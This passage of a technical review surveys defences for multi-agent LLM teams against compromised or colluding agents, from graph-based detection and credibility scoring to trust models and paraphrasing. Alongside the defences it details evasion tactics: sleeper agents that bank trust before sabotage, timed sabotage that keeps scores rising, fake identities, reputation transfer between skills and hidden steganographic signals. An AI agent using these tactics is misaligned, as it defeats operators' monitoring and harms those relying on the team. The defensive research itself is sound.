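The method needs an honest majority. If five agents all write to one another and four are honest and agree, those four contradict the attacker every time. The attacker scores −1 and each honest agent scores 1. The attacker then differs from the others by 2 on average and each honest agent by 0.5, so the program cuts off the attacker. If three of the five are attackers who back each other, the team adopts their answer. They score 1 and the two honest agents score −1. Each honest agent then differs from the others by 1.5 on average and each attacker by only 1, so the program cuts off the honest agents.

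Wu and colleagues say that the method also catches attackers who succeed, because their scores become unusually high. The formula makes that difficult in a short discussion. If the attacker has convinced everybody by the last round, every agent scores 1 in that round, and totals over three rounds can differ by at most 1.33. The scoring also starts from the final answer, so it can't begin until the discussion ends.

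This approach needs no training on a particular graph. Wu and colleagues varied the topology, the type of attack and the identity of the attacked agent over a series of MMLU questions. Node evaluation detected the attacker 92% of the time in a flat team and 94% in a hierarchical one, compared with 84% and 83% for G-Safeguard. Its lead was largest when the attacker copied another agent's answer and changed a few important words. Such a copy has almost the same embedding as the original, which probably explains why G-Safeguard did worse on it. The drawback of node evaluation is that a language model must judge every message sent.

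### How many of the agents cut are innocent?

The BlindGuard tests used only teams with exactly three compromised agents, and the detector always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. In practice, an operator doesn't know how many agents are compromised, and in most runs the number is probably zero.

Suppose a team has 20 agents and one is compromised. The detector's recall, the share of compromised agents that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 5% of honest agents by mistake. In one round it flags, on average,

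- 1 × 0.90 = 0.90 compromised agents
- 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 honest agents

About half of the agents it cuts are therefore innocent, even though both error rates look acceptable. The same detector would seem much better in a typical experiment. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier studies in using eight agents and three attacks. If three of the eight agents were compromised, the detector would flag an average of 2.7 compromised agents and 0.25 honest ones, so 92% of its cuts would be correct.

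The share of correct cuts is far lower when attacks are rare. If only one run in a hundred contains a compromised agent, the first rounds of a hundred runs will produce, on average, about 100 flags on honest agents and 0.9 on compromised ones, so fewer than 1% of cuts are justified. Within the one attacked team of 20, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% for nine out of ten cuts to be correct.

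Mistakes also accumulate if cuts are permanent. If the errors in each round are independent, the team of 20 loses an average of 2.7 honest agents in three rounds. The harm depends on which agents are lost. The purchasing team can manage without one analyst for a while, but it cannot place an order without the coder.

An operator could wait for two flags in a row before cutting an agent's links. If errors were independent between rounds, recall would drop to 81% and false alarms to 0.25%, and 94% of cuts would be correct. But errors are unlikely to be independent, since an honest agent that writes oddly in one round will probably write oddly in the next. Waiting also gives an attacker another round. A milder response is to keep the agent connected but give its answers less weight, as credibility scoring does.

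### Groups whose members look normal

If an analyst and the reviewer collude, each of their messages can look reasonable by itself, so a detector that reads messages separately can easily miss the collusion. The evidence is a pattern across messages, in which the reviewer approves whatever that analyst writes and criticises everyone else's work. Member agents are also poorly placed to see this pattern. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues for a separate monitor because each member sees only its own part of the conversation.

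Comparing an agent with its neighbours can also fail when agents collude, because a colluder will look consistent with its neighbours if most of them belong to the same conspiracy. Miao and colleagues give this as a reason for including the whole team's average in the comparison.

Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, search for the pattern directly. An auditor agent labels each message as support, questioning or plain information, and builds a graph of who supports and who questions whom. It then looks for three kinds of collusion:

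- In false consensus, the colluders endorse one another and attack those who disagree.
- In targeted suppression, they concentrate their criticism on one agent to destroy its standing.
- In group exclusion, they reject everything that outsiders say.

For false consensus, the program first finds clusters of agents that support each other, then gives each cluster the score

suspicion = α × loyalty + (1 − α) × aggression

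where loyalty is the density of support inside the cluster, aggression is the average intensity of its attacks on dissenters, and α sets the balance. For group exclusion, the share of outsiders attacked replaces aggression. For targeted suppression, the program starts with the victim: an agent that receives unusually heavy criticism, from a few sources, while its share of supportive messages falls sharply.

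Honest agents can produce the same graph. Two analysts who agree because the evidence favours one supplier will endorse each other and question a colleague who disagrees. GroupGuard therefore has a second stage, in which suspects answer "honeypot" questions designed to tempt a malicious agent into revealing itself. Each is multiple-choice, with options that run from benign to malicious. A program chooses the questions in advance by testing them on simulated agents known to be honest or malicious and keeping those that best separate the two groups. If an agent fails, the system permanently removes its outgoing links.

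The main tests used five agents, two of them colluding, with three open models and five sets of questions on maths, coding and general knowledge. Collusion made the attack stronger. In teams running on DeepSeek-V3.1, two attackers who spread misinformation independently succeeded 31.6% of the time on average, compared with 46.4% for two who staged a false consensus. GroupGuard's average detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 88%, depending on the model and the type of collusion. The honeypot raised detection of false consensus from 63.4% to 83.2%.

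Tao and colleagues also ran G-Safeguard on these attacks, and it did almost as well. GroupGuard's average was never more than 2.5 points higher, and it was slightly lower in one of the nine comparisons. AutoDefense, which analyses the text of responses, did badly, with averages between 54% and 79%. So the results support looking at the graph, but they give little reason to prefer GroupGuard's graph to G-Safeguard's. GroupGuard's clearer advantage is that it needs no training data.

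GroupGuard can only count visible support, so it can miss two agents that coordinate through a covert channel and vote for the same wrong answer without endorsing each other. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also imitate how honest agents interact.

### Correcting sentences instead of removing agents

Cutting an agent off also discards whatever it had right. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes repairing the agent's message instead. After each round, a verifier language model splits every response into sentences, marks each one true or false, assigns a confidence to each label, and corrects the sentences it marked false. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for its sentences marked false. If the score passes a threshold, the program inserts the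 corrections and the reasons for them into the agent's message and excludes the agent from the final vote.

The tests used five agents arranged in a tree, two of them attackers. The questions came from MMLU, CSQA and LogiQA, a set of logic problems, with 400 from each. The agents ran on Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The defence raised the share of questions answered correctly by an average of 36.8 percentage points, from about 33% to 70%.

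Most of the benefit came from the corrections. Averaged over the tests with coordinated attackers, teams got 30.3% right with no defence. Excluding suspects from the vote without correcting their messages raised this to 42.5%. Correcting the messages while letting everyone vote raised it to 62.7%, and doing both raised it to 69.6%. Excluding suspects from the vote helped less because their uncorrected lies had already changed the honest agents' answers by then.

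The method is limited by the verifier's knowledge. On LogiQA, where the difficulty is in the reasoning, G-Safeguard sometimes did better, reaching 52% to the verifier's 41% with GPT-5-Nano and coordinated attackers. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which the verifier found the false sentence but gave it a confidence of only 0.4, and they note that language models tend to be less confident about falsehoods than about truths. A sentence-by-sentence check would also miss true statements that mislead. Yang and colleagues cite work in which truthful reports led a group to a false belief. Because the suspicion score is a sum, a long honest message with several doubtful sentences can also get a higher suspicion score than a short one with a single decisive lie.

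Checking every sentence used 2.03 times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) as an undefended discussion. ARGUS, another defence that reviews and corrects messages with a language model, used 7.66 times as many.

### Checking a message before delivery

G-Safeguard runs at the end of a round, but within a round the agents speak in order, each reading what the agents before it have just written. Suppose the retriever passes on the request to change the supplier's bank details. G-Safeguard correctly flags the retriever and cuts its links, but the coordinator has already read the request and put it into the plan. In the next round, the coordinator passes the request to the coder along a link that nobody has reason to suspect.

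Removing the link leaves the text in the coordinator's memory, where it has to be removed separately. The agents that Xie and colleagues studied hardly ever dropped a false claim without help, so an operator cannot count on the coordinator to drop it. Some harm cannot be undone, such as when an agent has already sent out a secret. Wang and colleagues accept this as a limit of their method, since some agents are already compromised by the time it identifies an attacker.

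In Luo and colleagues' system, corrections can arrive in time because agents read each other's responses only in the next round. Another option is to hold every message until a guard has approved it. In *QuadSentinel* (2025), the guard checks each message against formal rules and the sender's accumulated threat score, then allows or denies it.

Shi and colleagues' SAIGuard tries to estimate how a message would affect the team if it were delivered. It embeds each agent's role, memory, tools and history, and attaches the new message to the recipient's embedding. A graph neural network then passes the effect along the links between agents, with each layer representing one round of conversation. The network predicts the state of each agent and of the whole team without running any of the agents.

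A second network, trained only on normal conversations, tries to reconstruct those states. It reconstructs unfamiliar states less accurately, so a large error suggests an abnormal message. The program intervenes if the error for any agent or for the whole team exceeds its threshold, which is the median error in normal runs plus three times a measure of how widely those errors vary. It blocks harmful messages from outside. If someone has altered a message between two honest agents, the program discards it and asks the sender to write it again.

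The team-wide error is meant to catch small changes that add up across agents. In a pilot with six agents, a tool attack shifted no single agent's state by more than 3%, but shifted the combined state by 51.78%. The size of that gap depends on how the program combines the states. If it takes a plain average, six shifts of at most 3% can produce a 52% shift only if the agents' states largely cancel out, leaving a small average to measure the shift against.

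Shi and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o-mini in four topologies:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.26% | 9.38% | 8.49% |
| Tool attack | 54.06% | 18.09% | 9.62% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.16% | 39.65% | 3.36% |
| Altered messages | 13.99% | 2.32% | 0.00% |
| Average attack success rate | 34.62% | 17.36% | 5.37% |

Much of the advantage comes from memory poisoning attacks. Checking early should help most against these, because false information stays in an agent's memory after the source's links are cut. For prompt injection, the two methods differ by less than a point.

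The simulation seems to matter less than the timing. When Shi and colleagues removed the simulation and kept the rest of the detector, recall on poisoned-memory messages fell from 99.0% to 96.7%, and precision, the share of flagged messages that were really harmful, fell from 98.4% to 95.2%. Missed messages roughly tripled, but a much simpler check before delivery would still catch nearly all the harmful ones. Precision would be lower in a team that is rarely attacked, because the test contained many harmful messages.

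Newer agents also seem to benefit from checks on messages. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), guards on the individual agents lowered the overall attack success rate from 27.1% to 7.8%, and adding checks on whether the topic of each message was permitted lowered it to 5.1%. Fixed rules about routing, message format and agents' capabilities alone lowered it only from 27.1% to 26.4%.

SAIGuard delays every message while inspecting it, and it needs access to every agent's memory and history, which makes it a valuable target. Its repair, which asks the sender to rewrite the message, also relies on the sender being honest. If the analyst is working for the worse supplier, a rewrite gives it a second chance to get the lie past the guard, and the operator still has to decide whether to cut the analyst's links.

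## Scoring agents' credibility and weighting their answers

When several agents answer the same question, a coordinator can take a vote, which lets the other agents outvote a compromised one without anyone having to identify it first. The simplest rule gives every agent one vote. Credibility scoring weights each vote by the agent's record, so an agent with a bad record loses influence but keeps its links to other agents.

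### How many liars an equal vote can survive

If a trustworthy coordinator collects one answer from each of seven agents and the honest agents all answer correctly, three liars lose by four votes to three. The limit is lower when no trusted party counts the votes and the agents must report them to one another. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), showed that n agents can then tolerate f faulty ones only if

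n ≥ 3f + 1

So seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones, and tolerating three takes ten agents.

The extra agents are necessary because a faulty agent can tell different members different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), illustrate this with three generals, which is why the limit is usually called the Byzantine limit. The same argument applies to a coordinator and two analysts. The coordinator tells the first analyst to buy from supplier A, and the second analyst reports that the coordinator told it to buy from supplier B. The first analyst sees the same messages whether the second analyst is lying or the coordinator gave two different orders, so it must follow its own order in case the coordinator is honest. An honest second analyst must do the same, so a dishonest coordinator can make two honest analysts act on different orders.

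Digital signatures stop agents from misreporting each other's messages. Lamport and colleagues show that honest agents can then reach agreement no matter how many others are faulty. But agreement only means that the honest agents act alike, and they still need a majority to win a vote. With signatures, Pease and colleagues require only 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f faulty ones, so a group of seven can tolerate three.

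None of these limits guarantees a correct answer. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan is clearly bad. This argument depends on the loyal generals' opinions being good evidence. Honest agents that share a model can all be wrong together, so the vote can fail even when there are no traitors.

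Suppose seven honest agents choose between two options and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent. Yang and colleagues note that shared sources, context or attacker influence can also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. A hostile web page that deceives one agent will probably deceive another running on the same model, so the number of faulty agents can jump from zero to several at once.

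The proofs also require the receiver of a message to know who sent it. According to *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), agent pipelines identify an agent by its position in the workflow, so another process that answers in the same position can pass for it. The system may then attach a credibility score to the wrong agent.

Weights become useful when the honest agents are fallible. If two of the same seven agents now always vote for the wrong option, and the others still make independent errors, the majority is right only 53% of the time, because two mistakes by honest agents are enough to give the wrong option a majority. If the coordinator knew which two to ignore, a majority of the remaining five would be right 84% of the time. A credibility score is an attempt to learn from experience which agents to ignore.

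### One round of credibility scoring

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, built a system that updates the scores after every question. In its main version, a round with five agents runs as follows:

1. Each agent drafts an answer. The program draws six links at random from the ten possible pairs, sometimes drawing the same pair twice, and linked agents exchange answers. Each agent may then revise its own.
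2. A coordinator, which is a language model that the operator trusts, receives all the answers and each agent's current score, and writes the team's answer.
3. A judge, which is another language model, gives the team's answer a reward r between −1 (harmful or wrong) and 1 (good).
4. The judge also estimates how much each agent contributed to that answer. The contributions sum to 1.
5. The program updates each agent's score.

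The rule for the update is

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r)

where η is the learning rate, which sets how fast the scores move. A large contribution is neither good nor bad by itself. It raises the score a lot if the team did well and lowers it a lot if the team did badly.

A formula can replace the coordinator when the agents do not communicate. The program turns each answer into an embedding, multiplies it by the agent's score, averages the results and selects the answer closest to that average. Suppose three compromised agents with scores of 0.3 give one answer and two honest agents with scores of 0.6 give another. The honest answer has a total weight of 1.2 against 0.9, so the average is closer to it and the program selects it.

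Teams without communication can also calculate contributions exactly, using the Shapley value from game theory. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in reward when its answer is added, taken over every order in which the answers could arrive. Suppose the two analysts vote for the better supplier and a compromised reviewer votes for the worse one. Let the reward be 1 for choosing the better supplier, −1 for choosing the worse, and 0 for a tie or no votes. If the reviewer's vote arrives first, it lowers the reward from 0 to −1. If it arrives last, it changes nothing, because the analysts' two votes outnumber it. Over all six orders, the reviewer's contribution averages −2/3 and each analyst's averages 5/6.

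These raw values have the wrong sign when the team fails. If the reviewer and one analyst both back the worse supplier, each has a raw value of −5/6, and multiplying it by a reward of −1 would raise their scores. In their conference slides, Ebrahimi and colleagues require the contributions to sum to 1. Dividing each raw value by the total, here −1, meets this condition and lowers the saboteurs' scores.

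Calculating the Shapley value requires a reward for every subset of agents. Five agents form 31 subsets and ten form 1,023. If the agents talk to each other, each subset needs its own conversation, because an agent's answer depends on which others it hears from. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore use the judge for such teams. The judge reads the message log and can see which agents changed their answers after hearing from others. The agents never see the resulting scores, so they cannot adjust their behaviour to them.

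### An agent that saves up trust

The weakness of any score based on past behaviour is an agent that behaves well until the moment it can do the most harm. Security researchers call it a sleeper. Take a team of five with scores of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.2. For ten rounds, the team does well and each agent contributes 0.2. Every round multiplies each score by 1.04, so all five agents reach

0.5 × 1.04^10 ≈ 0.74

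In round 11, the sleeper leads the team to a harmful answer. The reward is −1 and the sleeper's contribution is 0.6, so its score falls to

0.74 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.65

If the other four agents contributed 0.1 each, their scores drop to about 0.73. The sleeper therefore starts the next round with roughly nine-tenths of an honest agent's weight and a higher score than it began with. Three harmful rounds in a row would bring its score back only to about 0.50. If it sabotaged every fifth round and behaved well in between, its score would still rise by about 3% over each five-round cycle, because 1.04^4 × 0.88 is about 1.03.

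With the learning rate of 0.1 that Ebrahimi and colleagues used in their experiments, the sleeper's score would rise to 0.61 and then fall to 0.57. A higher rate would make the score fall faster, but it would also make honest agents' scores swing with every mistake by the judge. The rule also doesn't account for different stakes, because the lowest reward is −1 whether the team gets a sum wrong or pays a thief.

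The worked examples in the paper's appendix fit a slightly different rule, in which the program subtracts the average contribution before multiplying. In one failed round among five agents, where the average was 0.20, the agent that contributed 0.25 lost credibility, those that contributed 0.20 barely changed, and the one that contributed 0.15 gained. Under this rule, an average contributor gains no credibility in good rounds, so a sleeper would need to contribute more than average. If it contributed 0.4 in each of ten good rounds, its credibility would still reach 0.74, and the harmful round would lower it to 0.68.

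### What the tests found

Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tested teams of two honest agents and three adversaries told to introduce subtle errors. The agents and the coordinator ran on small open models from 2024 or earlier: LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion each. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, was the judge. For comparison, the same coordinator combined the answers without seeing the scores.

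On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, credibility scores raised LLaMA's accuracy from 23% to 42% when the agents were arranged in a chain in order of credibility. They raised Qwen's from 65% to 75.5% when the agents were linked at random. Most gains on the other tests were between 5 and 26 percentage points, though Mistral agents in the chain lost 7 points on open research questions. Gains were smaller when LLaMA agents answered without communicating: 3.6 points on GSM8K, 5.75 on the harder MATH problems and 2 on multiple-choice questions about mathematics and statistics.

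The number of adversaries made surprisingly little difference on those multiple-choice questions. With one to four adversaries among five agents, the coordinator that used credibility scores stayed within two points of 31% accuracy, while the one without scores never exceeded 24%. But the questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and accuracy near 31% would be of little use to an operator.

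Plain majority voting beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even with three adversaries among five agents. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which has difficulty assigning credit for a long chain of reasoning and so sometimes gave adversaries too much weight. Majority voting could work despite the adversarial majority because some adversaries switched to the right answer after reading honest agents' messages, so wrong answers often had no majority when the vote took place. A real attacker would be harder to persuade, so these tests probably overstate how well majority voting works and may overstate how well credibility scoring works too.

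A weaker judge did far more damage. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with LLaMA 3.2 as the judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. LLaMA 3.2 sometimes scored only two of the five agents, and the credibility scores fluctuated instead of separating honest agents from adversaries.

Even GPT-4o mini was an unreliable judge of code. It had a reference solution and a set of tests for each of 50 programming problems, yet it often gave full marks to programs that did not work. The team with credibility scores solved 16% of the problems when its agents were linked in a chain and 12% when they were linked at random, while a single LLaMA agent solved 32% before any communication. Running the tests would have given a more reliable reward than asking a model to predict their outcome.

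### Why a dishonest majority requires an honest judge

Ebrahimi and colleagues present their system's tolerance of a dishonest majority as distinctive. This is consistent with the Byzantine limit because the judge is an extra participant that the operator assumes is trustworthy.

Without such a participant, the problem has no solution. Suppose three compromised agents agree on supplier B and two honest agents agree on supplier A. If the three were honest and the two compromised, the votes could be the same. A program that uses only the votes has to make the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. This is why node evaluation, which scores agents by how far others take up their messages, fails with a dishonest majority. The judge tells the two cases apart using evidence about which answer is correct.

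The judge's accuracy limits how quickly the credibility scores improve. If the judge gets the sign of the reward right with probability q, and its mistakes do not favour any agent, the average reward it reports is the true one multiplied by 2q − 1. With a judge that is right 75% of the time, the scores therefore improve half as fast as with a perfect judge. At 50% they drift at random, and below 50% they tend to rise for saboteurs. Mistakes that favour one agent are worse, because they do not average out. An attacker could try to cause such mistakes by writing messages that persuade the judge.

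Ebrahimi and colleagues raise an objection to their own approach: an operator with a model good enough to judge the answers could ask that model the question directly. The objection is weaker when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with running a program's tests, or when the correct answer becomes known later. Otherwise, the operator is paying for five weaker agents plus two calls to the stronger model per round, one to assess the answer and one to divide the credit. Longer conversations cost more and can make the credit less accurate, because the system has to compress the log to fit the stronger model's input limit.

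### Trust that falls fast and recovers slowly

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed a trust score specifically for sleepers. Their defence screens the instructions that agents send each other. A small model passes the clearly harmless ones and sends the rest to a jury of other agents, chosen for their relevant roles and high trust scores. Each juror rates the risk and its own confidence in that rating. It votes to block the instruction if its risk rating exceeds a threshold, such as 0.85, and its vote is weighted by its trust score multiplied by its confidence.

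The outcome then changes the level of trust in the sender. Li and colleagues represent trust as a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing belief about an unknown probability, in this case the probability that the agent's next action is safe. Two running totals define the distribution: α for evidence of safe behaviour and β for evidence of unsafe behaviour.

- After a safe action, α rises by w.
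- After an unsafe action, β rises by w × Ψ.

trust = α / (α + β)

The factor w is larger for critical tasks. The penalty factor Ψ is much greater than 1, so one unsafe action outweighs many safe ones. If an agent's trust falls below 0.3, the program cuts all the agent's links and starts a replacement with the same role and an empty memory.

Unsafe actions lower trust much faster than safe ones restore it. For example, suppose w = 1, Ψ = 10, and an agent starts with α = 1 and β = 0, which gives it full trust, like every new agent. After ten safe actions, α is 11. One unsafe action then cuts trust from 1 to 0.52, a second cuts it to 0.35, and a third cuts it to 0.27, which triggers isolation. If the agent stops after one unsafe action, it needs 79 more safe ones to get back to 0.9. Under the multiplicative rule, the same sleeper agent lost only 12% of its score for one harmful round after ten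 safe ones.

A malicious agent can still gain by behaving safely for a long time first, because α has no upper limit. An agent with 100 safe actions behind it drops only to 0.91 after its first unsafe one and can commit 23 before the program isolates it. Reducing the weight of old evidence would fix this. If the program shrank both totals by a tenth before each update, α could never exceed 10, and two unsafe actions in a row would lead to isolation however long the agent had behaved well. However, an honest agent would also lose the benefit of its long record.

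Li and colleagues tested the defence in four frameworks for building agent teams, with five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Some coding agents were sleepers that activated on a trigger, and there was one adversarial task for every five ordinary programming problems. The average results were:

| Policy | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
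| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

These figures exclude attacks that the models refused on their own. AgentShield, a defence that checks each interaction without a history, blocked 48.7%. Removing DynaTrust's history-based trust updates lowered the share of attacks blocked from about 92% to 80% and raised false alarms from about 2.4% to 6.6%, averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model.

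Instant isolation blocks slightly more attacks but reduces the team's completed work by more than a fifth, because language models make occasional mistakes and the policy treats each one as an attack. DynaTrust tolerates isolated mistakes, but an honest agent that makes them often still loses trust. With Ψ at 10, an agent whose actions fail the check 5% of the time settles at a trust of about 0.66, and one at 10% settles at about 0.47. At 19%, the program isolates the agent. The formula cannot distinguish an erratic honest agent from a sleeper that attacks equally often, so raising Ψ to catch the sleeper sooner also removes the erratic agent sooner.

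Forgiveness also lets a sleeper avoid isolation for longer. In a run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper's trust fell at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time, and the program did not isolate it until turn 69. The jury could still block individual instructions before then.

The replacement agent reached a trust score of about 0.95 within three turns and correctly blocked an attack at turn 89. Restarting with an empty memory removes a planted instruction, but it would not remove harmful behaviour trained into the model itself, because the replacement runs on the same model. Li and colleagues also concede that colluding agents that dominate the jury on one subject could approve each other's instructions. The attacks in the test came from a collection of openly harmful requests, and a jury would have much less to notice if an analyst agent quietly favoured a worse supplier.

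### One attacker with many names

All scoring systems attach a record to an identity, and software can often create new identities with almost no effort. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proved that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as many participants unless all have nearly equal resources and everyone checks all identities at the same time. Neither condition is realistic in a large open network.

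Asking established members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If the system accepts anyone with q sponsors, q dishonest members can sponsor an unlimited number of fake identities. Fake identities also reduce the share of dishonest participants that a Byzantine fault-tolerant system can withstand. If the system can tolerate faults in a third of its identities, and each dishonest participant can present five identities, it can tolerate only a fifteenth of its participants being dishonest.

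Credibility weights give some protection, but only if new identities start with very little weight. Suppose two honest analysts have earned scores of 0.74 each, for a combined weight of 1.48. An attacker who registers three new agents at the default score of 0.5 has a combined weight of 1.5 and outvotes them without any record. Real registries already have this problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents and collecting feedback on them on public blockchains. In one category of agents offering a working service, 81% had feedback that the researchers traced to false identities. Among those that also had other feedback, removing the suspect ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points.

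In a closed team, the operator is the central authority and can guard against false identities by issuing each of the six purchasing agents a cryptographic credential and refusing votes from anyone else. The danger returns if agents can start sub-agents that also vote. Yang and colleagues observe that a claim to tolerate some fraction of malicious agents is incomplete until the system defines which agents count and how much trust a newly created agent inherits. Counting a parent and all its sub-agents as one voter would solve this problem. Reid and colleagues add that an attacker can achieve the effect of false identities by compromising real agents and making them act on its behalf, which credentials do not prevent.

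### Newcomers without a record

Choosing a starting score for new agents is hard. If they start at 0.5, any agent whose score has fallen below 0.5 can raise it by registering under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. If they start at zero, the multiplicative rule keeps them there permanently. DynaTrust gives every new agent full trust, which is reasonable when the operator creates all of them but dangerous in an open system.

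An operator can score new agents before giving them any influence by testing them on questions with known answers. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network of models that rank each other's answers. When a member's reputation falls below a threshold, the network resets it to zero and requires the agent to pass a full test of this kind. Testing filters out incompetent agents better than malicious ones, which can answer honestly until they pass. It still adds work for an attacker, who has to pass the test separately for each new identity.

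### Mutual praise

Agents can rate each other without a central judge, but colluders can give each other top marks. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) addresses this problem in file-sharing networks, where members had to avoid others that served fake files.

Each member i first scores every other member j by the number of good downloads minus bad ones, with negative totals set to zero. It then divides the scores by their sum, so that it has one unit of trust to distribute. Write c_ij for the share that i gives to j. A rating should count for more if it comes from a trusted member, so the program repeatedly recalculates

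trust in j = Σ_i c_ij × (trust in i)

until the numbers settle. They form the leading eigenvector of the matrix of ratings, which gives the algorithm its name. The method therefore uses the same kind of mathematics as the epidemic threshold, applied to the flow of trust instead of infection.

Two colluding agents that rate only each other can trap the trust that flows to them. Suppose the coordinator gives nine-tenths of its trust to an honest analyst and one-tenth to a compromised analyst that has done some decent work. The honest analyst gives all its trust to the coordinator, while the compromised analyst and a compromised reviewer give all theirs to each other. In every round, a little trust passes from the honest pair to the colluders and none comes back, so the colluders end up with all of it.

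Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by returning a fixed fraction of trust in each round to members the designers trust from the start. If the fraction is 20% and the coordinator is the only pre-trusted member, the coordinator ends up with 47% of the trust, the honest analyst with 34% and the two colluders with 19% between them. In the researchers' simulations, the algorithm was effective even when up to 70% of members belonged to a malicious group. The protection depends on choosing the pre-trusted members well, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that none may belong to such a group.

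Some anchor of this kind is unavoidable. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) recount a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function can be immune to false identities. A symmetric function treats all members alike and uses only the pattern of ratings, which an attacker can copy with invented members. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start instead from each buyer's own trusted contacts and follow real payments outward to the sellers of agent services. Using 66 million recorded transactions and simulated attackers, they estimate that manipulating the ratings of 813 buyers would cost an attacker 20% of what those buyers spent, making it about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard rule based on similarity between buyers.

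EigenTrust also assumes that members who provide good files give honest ratings. A sleeper can do good work and lie only in its ratings, so the operator should score each agent's work and ratings separately. Even an honest agent with a good record can pass on someone else's lie. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes attackers who compromise a low-reputation agent to steer a highly rated one that people believe without checking.

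*Fortytwo* looks for mutual praise directly by comparing how often each pair of members support each other with the expected rate, and sharply reduces the weight of pairs far above it. As with GroupGuard, honest analysts who are usually right can look suspicious too. The comparison works better if it covers only cases in which both members were later found wrong, since competence is less likely to explain shared errors, although members that run on the same model can still make the same mistakes.

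### A good record at the wrong task

Giving an agent a single score means treating it as equally reliable at everything. Xia and Wang studied 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, and a different agent did best with each of the phone, payment and music apps. In the purchasing team, a retriever might earn a high score by fetching price lists correctly, and its judgement of whether a supplier is likely to deliver on time would then count for too much.

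The obvious answer is a separate score for each skill, but most agents will have little record on any one of them. Xia and Wang therefore let related skills lend evidence to each other. With two skills, the estimate for the target skill is

(n₁ × s₁ + b × n₂ × s₂) / (n₁ + b × n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of past tasks in the target skill and the related skill, s₁ and s₂ are the average results, and b, between 0 and 1, sets how much evidence to borrow. They found that borrowing helps when agents differ widely, evidence is thin and the skills really are correlated. On real agents the gain was small.

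The same formula lets an attacker transfer a reputation from an easy task to an important one. If the agent has never tried the target skill, n₁ is 0, b and n₂ cancel out and the estimate equals s₂. A single perfect result on an easy task therefore gives the agent a perfect estimate for the important one, however small b is. In a simulated attack, Xia and Wang raised the average competence gap between the chosen agent and the best available one from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1.

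One proposed defence is to refuse to borrow evidence from other skills for any agent with no direct record in the target skill. This limits the attack but doesn't end it. With b at 0.1, an agent that has failed its only target task but completed 100 low-value tasks in other skills still gets an estimate of 10/11, or 0.91. Requiring a minimum number of direct successes before an agent handles anything valuable would be safer, although honest newcomers would wait longer for such work.

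### When nobody can check the answer

These skill scores are based on results that a program can verify, such as whether a payment went through. A verified result is equally good evidence whoever reports it. Many decisions that operators care about have no result that a program can verify. For example, a team placing an order can't look up which supplier will turn out to be the better choice.

The research questions in the credibility experiments had no single correct answer, so an agent's score measured how well it satisfied the judge. In the version without communication, the judge gave partial credit to 89% of the LLaMA team's answers and full marks to none. Because the rewards differed so little, they provided little information for updating the scores. The judge might also reward a confident, well-written argument for the worse supplier more than a hesitant one for the better supplier.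 If this happened over many rounds, the persuasive agent's advantage would grow.

If the judge has no real basis for a reward, the operator can set r to 0, which leaves every score unchanged. The operator can also mix in past purchases whose outcomes it knows, provided that the agents cannot tell these from live ones, because a sleeper that recognises a test will pass it. The most informative evidence is whether the parts arrive on time. To use it, the system has to record what each agent recommended and update the scores months after the vote.

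## Paraphrasing messages to break hidden signals

An agent with a good record can still secretly collude with another agent. Suppose the compromised analyst in the purchasing team wants the reviewer to support the worse supplier, but only on large orders. It sends the reviewer an accurate summary of the offers, whose wording signals whether to support that supplier this time. A content filter won't block the summary, because every sentence is true and on topic. Topology control leaves the link between the two agents in place, because the reviewer needs it to check the analyst's drafts. Searching the graph for groups that endorse one another also fails if the two never openly agree.

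A trusted model paraphrases every message before delivery, and the recipient sees only the new version. This means no one has to work out which messages are suspicious.

### Secret collusion

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines secret collusion as collusion through hidden channels that look innocent. The agents use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another.

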